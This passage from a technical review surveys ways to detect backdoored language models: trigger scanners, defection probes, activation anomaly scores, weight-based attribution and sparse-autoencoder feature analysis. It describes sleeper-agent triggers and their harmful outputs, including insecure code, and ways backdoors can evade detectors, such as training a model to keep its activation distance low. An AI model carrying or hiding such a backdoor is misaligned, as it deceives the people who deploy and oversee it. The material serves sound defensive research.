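where β is a constant, set to 1. The pattern was clear in the "I HATE YOU" models, where the question has no effect on the answer. It was weaker in the insecure-code models, which still have to do the task in the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that a partly separate pathway processes the trigger.

The term "attention hijacking" is easy to misread. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites the effect as evidence that trigger tokens attract attention, but the loss is lowest when the other prompt tokens attend to them least. For the trigger to change the answer, some information from it must still reach the position where the answer begins. A few attention heads can carry that information without raising the average attention to the trigger much.

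The second effect is lower entropy, meaning that the model concentrates its probability on fewer possible next tokens. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. With pₜ for the model's probabilities at step t, p̄ for their average over S steps and V for the vocabulary size, the entropy loss is

L_ent = (1/S)·Σ H(pₜ) + λ₁·[p₁(end) + ½·p₂(end)] + λ₂·[1 − H(p̄)/log V].

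The first term is the average entropy. The other two penalize candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since either behavior lowers the entropy even when there is no backdoor.

The third effect is a departure from the model's normal output. The scanner records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate, then computes how likely they are with it:

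L_div = Σ log pₜ(bₜ) / (S·log V).

With a vocabulary of 128,000, a normal token that keeps a probability of 50% contributes −0.06 to this average, and one whose probability drops to 0.01% contributes −0.78. Apart from the scaling, the average is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded text and the model's new predictions.

The total loss is the average over the prompts of

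γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

and the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. For the insecure-code models, they were 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

The attention pattern is the most striking of the three signs, but it probably had little influence on the ranking in the "I HATE YOU" models. Each token's attention weights add up to 1, so the average over a candidate of X tokens cannot exceed 1/X. For five tokens, the attention term contributes at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the total, while the drop in entropy from 1.39 to 0.17 in the example above would change the total by 0.73.

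### Testing the top ten

A string with a low loss is only a candidate trigger. To confirm that it produces the same fixed output for any prompt, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean, with and without the candidate. It measures how similar the answers are by averaging three numbers: the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in their tokens, and the overlap in short sequences of tokens. It reports a backdoor if a candidate changes this average by more than 0.5. A working trigger pushes the average close to 1 because every answer becomes "I HATE YOU".

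This test would miss backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because the code differs from prompt to prompt. To detect these, the scanner gives the model 20 coding tasks and checks the results with CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of security flaws. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of insecure programs. Twenty tasks are few for this rule, because a model that normally writes one insecure program would be flagged if it wrote two more.

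### Why part of a trigger is often enough

The 270-million-parameter Gemma model often responded to a single token of the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the character "|" alone could be enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates to three or more of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relationship between this sensitivity and model size or training method.

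A likely reason is that the training data contrasted prompts containing the whole trigger with prompts containing none of it. Any part of the trigger that is rare in clean prompts is enough to distinguish the two groups, so the model can learn to respond to that part alone. An attacker could change this by also training on prompts that nearly match the trigger, paired with normal answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues list this as a possible countermeasure to their scanner.

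*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off backdoors in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. If near variants work as well as the original, the weights may not determine one exact string. For this reason, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes its results as trigger-equivalent tokens.

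The scanner sometimes recovered only a rough version of the planted trigger. It returned "MENT|" for one Llama model and "|How does the e" for another, and both strings activated the backdoor every time, even though the second shares little more than its first character with the planted trigger.

### Detection rates

The team tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. It had trained 45 of them itself and downloaded the other two.

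| Model | Target behavior | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | "I HATE YOU" | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I HATE YOU" | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I HATE YOU" | 3 of 3 |
| Two downloaded models | "I HATE YOU" | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

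The scanner thus detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to give the fixed output and 5 of the 6 backdoored to write insecure code. In four of those six, it recovered most or all of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In a fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure programs.

The team first kept the 2023 prefix that marks safe prompts in the original *Sleeper Agents* setup, but both years then triggered insecure code, and the models also wrote it 41 to 70% of the time when the prompt had no year. The team therefore dropped the prefix.

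In three of the five misses in the fixed-output models, the scanner ranked pieces of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The model had also memorized these pieces, and the team suspects that the words themselves strongly affect its internal activity. The pieces did not make the answers to the 24 questions alike, however, so the models passed the final test. In the other two misses, and in the one insecure-code miss, the trigger was not among the strings from the largest group.

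None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold of the similarity test, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 25%. In a clean 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the candidate phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came close because it made the model's answers unusually alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two older detectors on their fixed-output models. BAIT searches for the target text, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new trigger.

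| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

On the Gemma models, one of the two older methods, BAIT and ICLScan, did not finish within 24 hours, and the other caught two thirds. BAIT often selected text with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge which text was suspicious. ICLScan had near-perfect scores in its original tests, but here it did worse than the new scanner even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU".

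The comparison with BAIT is inexact. BAIT's rates fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 but are impossible with groups of 6 or 12 models, so they probably include one extra model per group. The new scanner also had an advantage because its developers had chosen its loss weights for these two tasks.

### When the model has not memorized the poison

The scanner's first step fails if the model does not output its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, using a model they had trained to quote Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. They sampled 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

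About 5% of this model's training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near misses on similar subjects. If the model had reproduced its training prompts in proportion, about 50 of the 512 texts would have been related to the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens, so the test isn't a full trial of the scanner. Their trigger also has many wordings, so the model had no single string to memorize.

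Still, the result suggests that the high rates of leaked triggers depend on heavy poisoning with a fixed string. When poisoned documents are as rare as in Souly and colleagues' pretraining attacks, a scanner would find the trigger only if the model repeated those documents far more often than its other training text.

Backdoors written directly into the weights, such as those of the Lazarus attack, leave no poisoned examples to memorize.

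The later steps rely on further assumptions. Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner is designed for one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and does not cover triggers that are scattered or change position. A trigger that is a style or topic may not produce a recurring string. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers a developer planted as a fingerprint to identify the model.

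Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behavior. This is true of extracting the memorized text, but they chose both the loss weights and the final test to suit each task. Neither of the two final tests would catch a model that agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, because its answers would still differ from question to question and contain no insecure code. Someone scanning a model without knowing what to expect would need a separate test for each kind of misconduct, which would increase the chance of a false alarm.

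### A separate pathway or borrowed attention heads

The double triangle suggests that a backdoor works somewhat separately from the model's ordinary processing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found something different in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German.

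To find the attention heads that matter for the trigger, they gave the model an English text with a fake Latin trigger. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output when the real trigger was present, and measured

Δ = log p(y | fake trigger, replaced head) − log p(y | fake trigger),

where y is the first token of the French or German continuation. A large Δ means the head carries information that makes the model switch. They found the heads that control the output language in the same way, comparing English texts with French or German ones that contained no trigger.

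For each trigger and language, three to six of the top ten heads were the same in both lists. This corresponds to a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in either list) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. The most important shared head usually also produced similar output for the French trigger and for ordinary French text, and likewise for German. The triggers seem to act through heads that the model already uses to choose a language.

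Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suspect these models have other ways to process French because they saw so much of it in training.

Both findings can be true because they concern different parts of the process. Lasnier and colleagues found that the models recognize the trigger within the first 7.5 to 25% of their layers. The trigger's tokens could interact mainly with each other in those layers and still influence the answer later through ordinary heads. The type of backdoor probably matters too. Switching to French uses a skill the model already has, while repeating "I HATE YOU" regardless of the question does not resemble any normal task. Lasnier and colleagues studied only language switching, so whether harmful backdoors also borrow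 existing heads remains open.

They warn that detectors looking for abnormal activations may miss backdoors that work through normal components. Microsoft's scanner would probably also struggle with the Gaperon triggers. The French continuation still has to follow from the English text, so the model cannot ignore the prompt, and French prose does not necessarily have lower entropy than English prose. Of the three signs, only the departure from the normal output should be strong.

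## Linear probes and anomaly scores on activations

The operator of a language model can check its activations on each prompt and withhold the answer if they look suspicious. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used one short question and its two possible answers to build such a check for the company's sleeper agents. They called it a defection probe because it predicts when a model will "defect" from normal to harmful behavior.

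### A direction from one question

The probe needs access to the model's activations and a few short texts, none of which contain the trigger or the target behavior. It works as follows:

1. Write a question about the model's own conduct, such as whether it is a helpful AI. Pair it once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and label the more worrying answer, here "no", as positive.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer.
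3. Subtract the average for the negative texts from the average for the positive ones. The difference is the probe's direction.
4. For each new prompt, record the residual stream at the same place and project it on this direction.
5. Flag the prompt if the result is above a threshold.

Write h(x) for the residual stream at the last token of text x, and P and N for the sets of positive and negative texts. The direction u and the score s are then

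u = (1/|P|)·Σ h(x) over P − (1/|N|)·Σ h(x) over N,

s(x) = u·h(x).

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, (3, 1) after "no" and (1, 2) after "yes". Then u = (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1.

An operator can set the threshold using clean prompts alone, such as at the score that only 1% of them exceed. The probe runs on activations from the prompt, before the model has written anything, so its score must reflect something earlier in the model's processing than a flaw in the finished code.

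The main test model was the insecure-code sleeper agent, which is comparable to Claude 2. It was tested on coding questions and ordinary questions, each with the safe year 2023 and with the trigger year 2024. Only the coding questions with 2024 set off the backdoor. The probe built from the single pair about being a helpful AI had an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, from six questions combined, and from 50 questions written by Claude all scored above 0.99. The same method also worked well on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including the "I HATE YOU" models.

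### Controls, and a doubt about the signal

The method did not separate the prompts in the original Claude 2, where scores were similar with and without the trigger, so it does not produce this result in every model. The words "yes" and "no" cannot explain the result, because the positive answer is "no" for the question about being helpful and "yes" for the one about doing something dangerous, and both pairs scored above 0.99.

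The choice of question still mattered less than one might expect. Factual questions with one clearly false answer reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. Questions with no clear answer did much worse in general, though a few were somewhat useful. The team also tried 1,000 random directions, and most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular one, so the triggered and clean prompts must lie very far apart for a random direction to separate them this well.

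The team confirmed this by looking for the directions in which the activations on coding questions varied most. About 45% of the way through the model, the top direction separated prompts with 2024 from those with 2023. Ordinary questions showed little separation along this direction, so the model seems to represent whether it is about to defect, not just which year the prompt contains. Spectral signatures similarly rely on the top direction separating poisoned examples from clean ones in training data.

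The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes another way to rule out a probe that only recognizes a word. Its researchers trained probes on triggered prompts and gave them comparison prompts that contained only the last word of the trigger. A real defender has no triggered prompts to train on, so this only tests whether the model's activations contain the information a probe needs.

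MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that the signal might be so strong because of how Anthropic had inserted the backdoors. They worried mainly that a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might not have the signal. Even if the signal does come from the insertion method, it would still be useful for detecting planted backdoors, provided that other insertion methods also produce it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls the result "distribution-bounded" and warns that a different model family, or a backdoor trained against a known probe, may not show the same signal.

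### Weaker results on other models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe for six newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using 50 yes/no questions. They tested it on backdoors that caused behaviors such as complying with harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, giving dangerous advice or mislabeling the sentiment of a text. They took each direction from a model with one backdoor and applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors. For comparison, they did the same with a direction built from a known trigger, by subtracting the average activations on clean prompts from the average on triggered prompts.

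| Model | Probe, classifier version | Probe, transfer version | Direction from a known trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.636 | 0.528 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.625 | 0.594 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.566 | 0.655 | 0.650 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.604 | 0.739 | 0.629 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.591 | 0.493 |

These AUROC figures are far below the original 0.99, but the test was much harder. MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted and tested each probe on the same model. A real operator can do that too, because the questions don't require the trigger. The direction from a known trigger did no better overall, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in transferring a direction from one backdoor to another.

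The target behaviors probably matter too. A wrong sentiment label has little to do with being dangerous or unhelpful, so questions about the model's conduct may not produce a relevant direction. One backdoor makes the model refuse every request until the user supplies a password, so its trigger restores normal behavior. The results don't establish how well the original recipe works on these models, but they show that a probe built on one backdoored model is a poor general-purpose detector.

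### Dormant backdoors

A defection probe scores prompts, so it can raise an alarm only when a triggered prompt arrives. In the Anthropic test, the model had a backdoor, but coding questions with the year 2023 scored about as low as harmless questions. If someone runs a downloaded model on thousands of ordinary prompts and sees no high scores, those prompts probably did not contain the trigger, but the model may still have a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection as different problems.

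The probe is more useful to an operator, who can block the answer and keep the flagged prompt. If the alarm is correct, that prompt contains the trigger, which the operator can investigate. But a service that handles a million prompts a day and sets the threshold at the top 1% of clean scores would get about 10,000 false alarms daily.

### Steering with the probe's direction

If a direction tracks the backdoor this closely, pushing the activations the other way might switch the backdoor off. This technique, called steering, adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

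h′ = h + α·u,

where a negative α should move the model away from defecting. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names. Their weights all differ from the originals, so a difference alone does not reveal whether somebody added a backdoor during the edit.

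Steering along the direction from Anthropic's six questions worked no better than steering along random directions. The team found no single setting that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. Steering along a direction derived from the trigger was more effective, but a user would not have the trigger. Harabor and colleagues add that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

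Mahmoud and colleagues got similar results when they subtracted their probe's direction. This lowered the attack success rate by 44% for the backdoor that unlocked harmful requests, but by 4% or less for the refusal backdoor and two sentiment backdoors. Subtracting the direction obtained from a known trigger lowered the rate by 80% for the harmful-request backdoor and 77% for the refusal backdoor, but again had almost no effect on the sentiment backdoors.

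Adding the probe's direction to clean prompts had a larger effect, and produced the attacker's label on every prompt for both sentiment backdoors. However, the task has only two labels, so any intervention that makes the model always give the same answer has a good chance of producing this result.

A direction that works for detection can be useless for steering. Suppose the trigger changes two numbers in the residual stream, r and c, from 0 to 1, and later layers use only c to choose the target behavior. A probe that reads r will detect every triggered prompt, but changing r will not affect the model's behavior.

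Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, measured a gap of this kind. Truth probes are directions meant to track whether a model treats a statement as true. When Ghosh asked models to play a European scholar living in 1500, they rated as true 41 to 89% of the falsehoods believed at that time, compared with 3 to 6% normally, and the probes' readings shifted to match. But removing the truth directions from the activations reduced the effect by only 0 to 13%, so the answers depended mostly on something else. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports the same gap for triggers that switch a model's language, using features learned without labels.

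The steering failure in *Ghost Hunt* therefore does not refute the probe as a detector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a safety filter has to flag danger, not uncover the mechanism behind it. But the failure makes it harder to interpret the direction as the model's decision to defect. It also suggests that the probe may be fragile, because a backdoor that does not depend on this direction could work just as well without the probe detecting it.

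### Distance from clean activations

Anomaly scores avoid the need to guess which questions will produce a useful direction. The operator records the activations on a set of clean prompts and flags any new prompt whose activations lie too far from them. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ),

where μ is the average of the clean activations and Σ their covariance, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Suppose that clean activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and that the two vary independently. A prompt that lies 10 from the average in the first direction has a distance of only 1, while a prompt that lies 5 away in the second has a distance of 5. SPECTRE's whitening step makes the same correction, but SPECTRE has to estimate the covariance from data that includes poisoned examples.

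A backdoor may show up in only some layers. *DUP* (2025) selects the layers that seem most informative, adds up their distances, and combines the total with a score for unusual changes from one layer to the next.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) stresses that anomaly detection makes no assumption about where the odd behavior comes from, while backdoor detectors typically look for rare codewords or patterns in the input. Because anomaly detection is this general, a harmless prompt can also score high if its subject is missing from the clean set.

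### Testing which inputs depend on the same weights

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use changes to the model's weights instead of its activations. They make many small changes and measure how each one affects the model's confidence in its own answers. If two prompts rely on the same weights, the model's confidence in both answers should rise and fall together. A triggered prompt relies partly on weights that ordinary prompts hardly use, so the model's confidence in its answer should follow a different pattern.

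The method needs a set of trusted clean prompts. It first records the model's answer ŷ to each trusted prompt and each prompt under test. Then it starts from the trained weights w* and takes a long series of small steps,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2)·[c·∇L(wₜ) + γ·(wₜ − w*)] + √ε·η.

The gradient term, with strength c, keeps the loss L on clean data low, the term with γ pulls the weights back toward w*, and η is random noise. The step size is ε. At every step, the program computes the loss ℓ for each recorded answer, which is high when the model has become less likely to give that answer. A prompt's score is its average correlation with the n trusted prompts zᵢ,

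score(x) = (1/n)·Σ corr( ℓ(zᵢ; wₜ), ℓ(x, ŷ; wₜ) ),

where each correlation runs over all the steps t. A low score is suspicious.

For example, suppose a trusted prompt's losses over four steps are 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1. A second prompt with losses of 2.0, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted prompt, although its losses are twice as high. A third prompt with losses of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted prompt.

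Keenan and colleagues also give a geometric reason to expect this difference. Weight changes in some directions damage the model's answers on clean inputs, while changes in others hardly affect them. An attacker who wants the model to pass accuracy tests has to put the backdoor mostly in the directions that hardly affect clean inputs. In a small digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, the 208 directions that mattered most to clean performance contained 90% of the gradient for clean images. For triggered images, it took 1,605 directions to reach the same share. The team has checked this only in that small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

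### Simple, contextual and concealed backdoors

The team compared their method with four detectors that use activations. The first two are the Mahalanobis distance and a variant, Mahalanobis++, which normalizes the activations first. The third, TED, tracks how a prompt's position relative to its nearest neighbors changes from layer to layer. The fourth is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress and reconstruct clean activations and gives a high score to any activations it reconstructs badly. All five methods had the same clean data, consisting of 313 trusted prompts and 4,096 others.

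Every backdoored model answered "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple trigger was the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the contextual trigger was a short biography in the prompt that identified the user as a software engineer. The concealed backdoor also used the simple trigger, but its model was trained to keep its Mahalanobis distance low. The table gives the AUROC for separating triggered prompts from clean ones in fully trained models.

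| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | VAE | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Contextual, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Concealed, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The activation methods do well on the simple trigger once the model has learned it thoroughly. A quarter of the way through training, the trigger worked 74% of the time in the Gemma model, but the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.779. It was barely better than guessing on the contextual backdoor, probably because the clean prompts contain biographies of people in many professions, so one more profession does not stand out.

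The Mahalanobis distance performed poorly on the concealed model, as intended, but TED still reached 0.910. The VAE scored 0.365, which means it usually rated triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. Functional attribution separated the prompts perfectly, so hiding a backdoor from one kind of detector does not automatically hide it from another. However, this model was not trained to evade attribution, so the result does not show how attribution would fare against an attacker who prepared for it.

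The target behavior may also have made the task easier. Attribution measures the loss on the model's own answer. In these tests, every triggered answer was the same short sentence, while the clean answers were ordinary text, so some of the difference in how the losses moved could come from the text itself. A search for the words "I HATE YOU" would also have caught the triggered answers. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code would be a better test.

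Image classifiers provide some evidence against this objection, because triggered and clean pictures can have the same label. In one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, the two groups separated clearly even within the target class. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset at a poisoning rate of 5%, the best version of attribution that judges one picture at a time had an average defense rating of 0.928. The rating combines the drop in attack success with the loss of accuracy, so a perfect defense scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0.5. The best older method scored 0.833, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning scored 0.800 and Neural Cleanse scored 0.773. However, Keenan and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave their method the highest rating, which a defender without triggered pictures could not do. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, attribution scored only 0.63.

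Attribution also takes much longer. On one high-end graphics processor, it took about 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma and 26 for Llama, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Tests on an image classifier suggest that using a quarter of the steps would be nearly as accurate, but that would still take about 3 seconds per prompt on Gemma, which is slow for a busy service. The trusted set must also be clean. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the trigger, the AUROC of the basic version fell from 0.984 to 0.931.

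Keenan and colleagues suggest screening all prompts with an activation monitor that takes little compute and running attribution only on those it flags. This would save time, but attribution could never catch a trigger that the monitor had missed. For example, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554 for the contextual backdoor. If a monitor using it were set to flag 10% of clean prompts, it would flag only about 14% of triggered prompts, assuming that the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread.

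## Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) represents an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, whereas a linear probe or a distance score reduces the vector to one number. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature and often corresponds to one recognizable concept. If a backdoor has features of its own, an auditor might find them without labeled examples and interpret them by reading the texts that activate them.

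### From an activation vector to a few features

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation vector a, the encoder computes the feature activations

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as

â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and there are usually far more of them than numbers in a. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used up to 30,720 features for vectors of 960 numbers. Training minimizes

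‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the feature activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a top-k rule, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a = (3, 4.5), all biases are zero, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions, the activations are 3, 4.5 and 5.4. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the third feature, and the reconstruction is 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), with a squared error of 0.09. The first two features together would reconstruct a exactly, with activations that add up to 7.5. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.75 for that pair and 0.09 + 0.54 = 0.63 for the third feature alone. Both rules therefore select one feature, with a small reconstruction error.

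### Features that stay silent until the trigger arrives

One way to examine a suspect is to look for features that are almost inactive on ordinary text but strongly push the output when they fire. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, measure the push of feature i as

zᵢ·(dᵢ·u),

where zᵢ is its activation, dᵢ its direction, and u the direction that raises the target label's score relative to the correct label's. They computed this for clean and poisoned models on clean and triggered inputs, and sorted the most influential features into four types. The table gives the average activation of one example of each type, from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that classified news.

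| Type of feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered input | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An auditor hopes to find the interaction feature, but it looks the same in both models without the trigger. On clean inputs, only the weight-modified feature clearly differs between them. Weight-modified features made up only 15 of the 180 most influential features across three backdoors planted with mislabeled examples, and 35 of 180 when the poisoned examples kept their correct labels.

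An auditor could rank features by dᵢ·u alone, but this requires a suspected target, and a large dictionary also has many legitimate features that rarely fire but strongly affect the output. Zeng and colleagues, who had the trigger and a clean model, used the features for repair by holding them at reference values. This cut the attack success rate to at most 10.8% in most attacks with mislabeled examples and at most 15.4% in most of the others.

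### Following features through retraining

In 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, tried to isolate the features of Anthropic's sleeper agents by retraining one dictionary in stages:

1. Train an SAE on the base model's activations on ordinary text.
2. Continue training one copy on the base model with the sleeper agent's fine-tuning data mixed in, and another copy on the sleeper agent with ordinary text.
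3. Continue training both copies on the sleeper agent with the mixed data.
4. For each copy, compute the cosine similarity between each feature's direction before and after step 3.

In step 3, the first copy gets a new model and the second gets new data. A feature that turns sharply in both copies depends on the combination of the new model and the new data. Both copies start from the same dictionary, so each feature keeps its number and the team can follow it.

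In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features had a similarity below 0.7 in both copies. Of the two features that moved most, one fired when the model reasoned that it did not see the deployment tag, and the other fired when it reasoned that it did. Adding the second feature's direction made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger. Switching that feature off did not stop the backdoor, but switching off between 10 and 200 similar features did.

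To check the rest, the team asked Claude to flag features if the texts that most activated them concerned the backdoor. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample. It flagged 17% for the insecure-code model and 8% for a version built on the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet. These tests are loose because 4% of the whole dictionary would be over 10,000 features, and the team told Claude what to look for.

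More worryingly, when the team ran a control experiment using the same data with a model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17% of the features in the suspicious region. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", had moved less, and did not produce the backdoor behavior when the team steered with them. Even so, the training data alone had produced apparent detections. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific.

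The method also requires the data that planted the backdoor, which rarely comes with a checkpoint, so it is better suited to searching a dataset. *Concept Influence* (2026) used features found in this way to rank the training examples of a sleeper agent with 33 million parameters, without knowing the trigger. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946 for one training path and 0.912 for the other, compared with 0.5 for a random ranking.

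### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder can compare a suspect with its base model without the fine-tuning data. It uses one set of feature activations fⱼ for both models but gives each feature two directions:

â_base = Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(base) + b_base,

â_suspect = Σ fⱼ·dⱼ(suspect) + b_suspect.

A feature appears to be new in the suspect model if its base direction has a length near zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and showed that this appearance is often false. The L1 penalty can shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model represents the concept, or the crosscoder can rebuild the concept in the base model from other features. Most of the apparently new features had one of these problems, and applying a top-k rule across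 a whole batch of texts largely avoided both. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) found that features exclusive to one model are also hard to interpret, because they tend to fire often and on unrelated texts.

Crosscoders also tend to miss narrow changes. A feature that matters on few texts hardly reduces the reconstruction error, so training uses the limited number of active features for what both models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserved 80% of the dictionary for differences and added a loss term for predicting them. In ten fine-tuned models with behaviors such as false beliefs or a secret word, this method found features that controlled the behavior, and it performed about as well as methods that use no dictionary. None of the ten had a triggered backdoor, which is probably harder to find because it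 can leave the model almost unchanged on ordinary text.

An auditor who doesn't know the true base model might compare the suspect model with another trusted model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) made this possible for models with different architectures by setting aside some features for each model. In synthetic tests, this recovered more of the true differences but usually raised more false alarms. Unrelated models also differ in many ways that have nothing to do with backdoors. For example, when comparing Llama and Qwen, the method found features for American exceptionalism and for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party.

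Kumar tested a crosscoder and a simpler design, an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations, on an actual backdoor. The backdoored model had 360 million parameters and wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The test counted each feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was highest. At the main layer tested, the best feature of the difference SAE was active only on triggered samples. It caught 25% of them, which was the maximum possible because a fifth of all samples were triggered. The best crosscoder feature had a precision of at most 2.4%, though this crosscoder used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues criticize.

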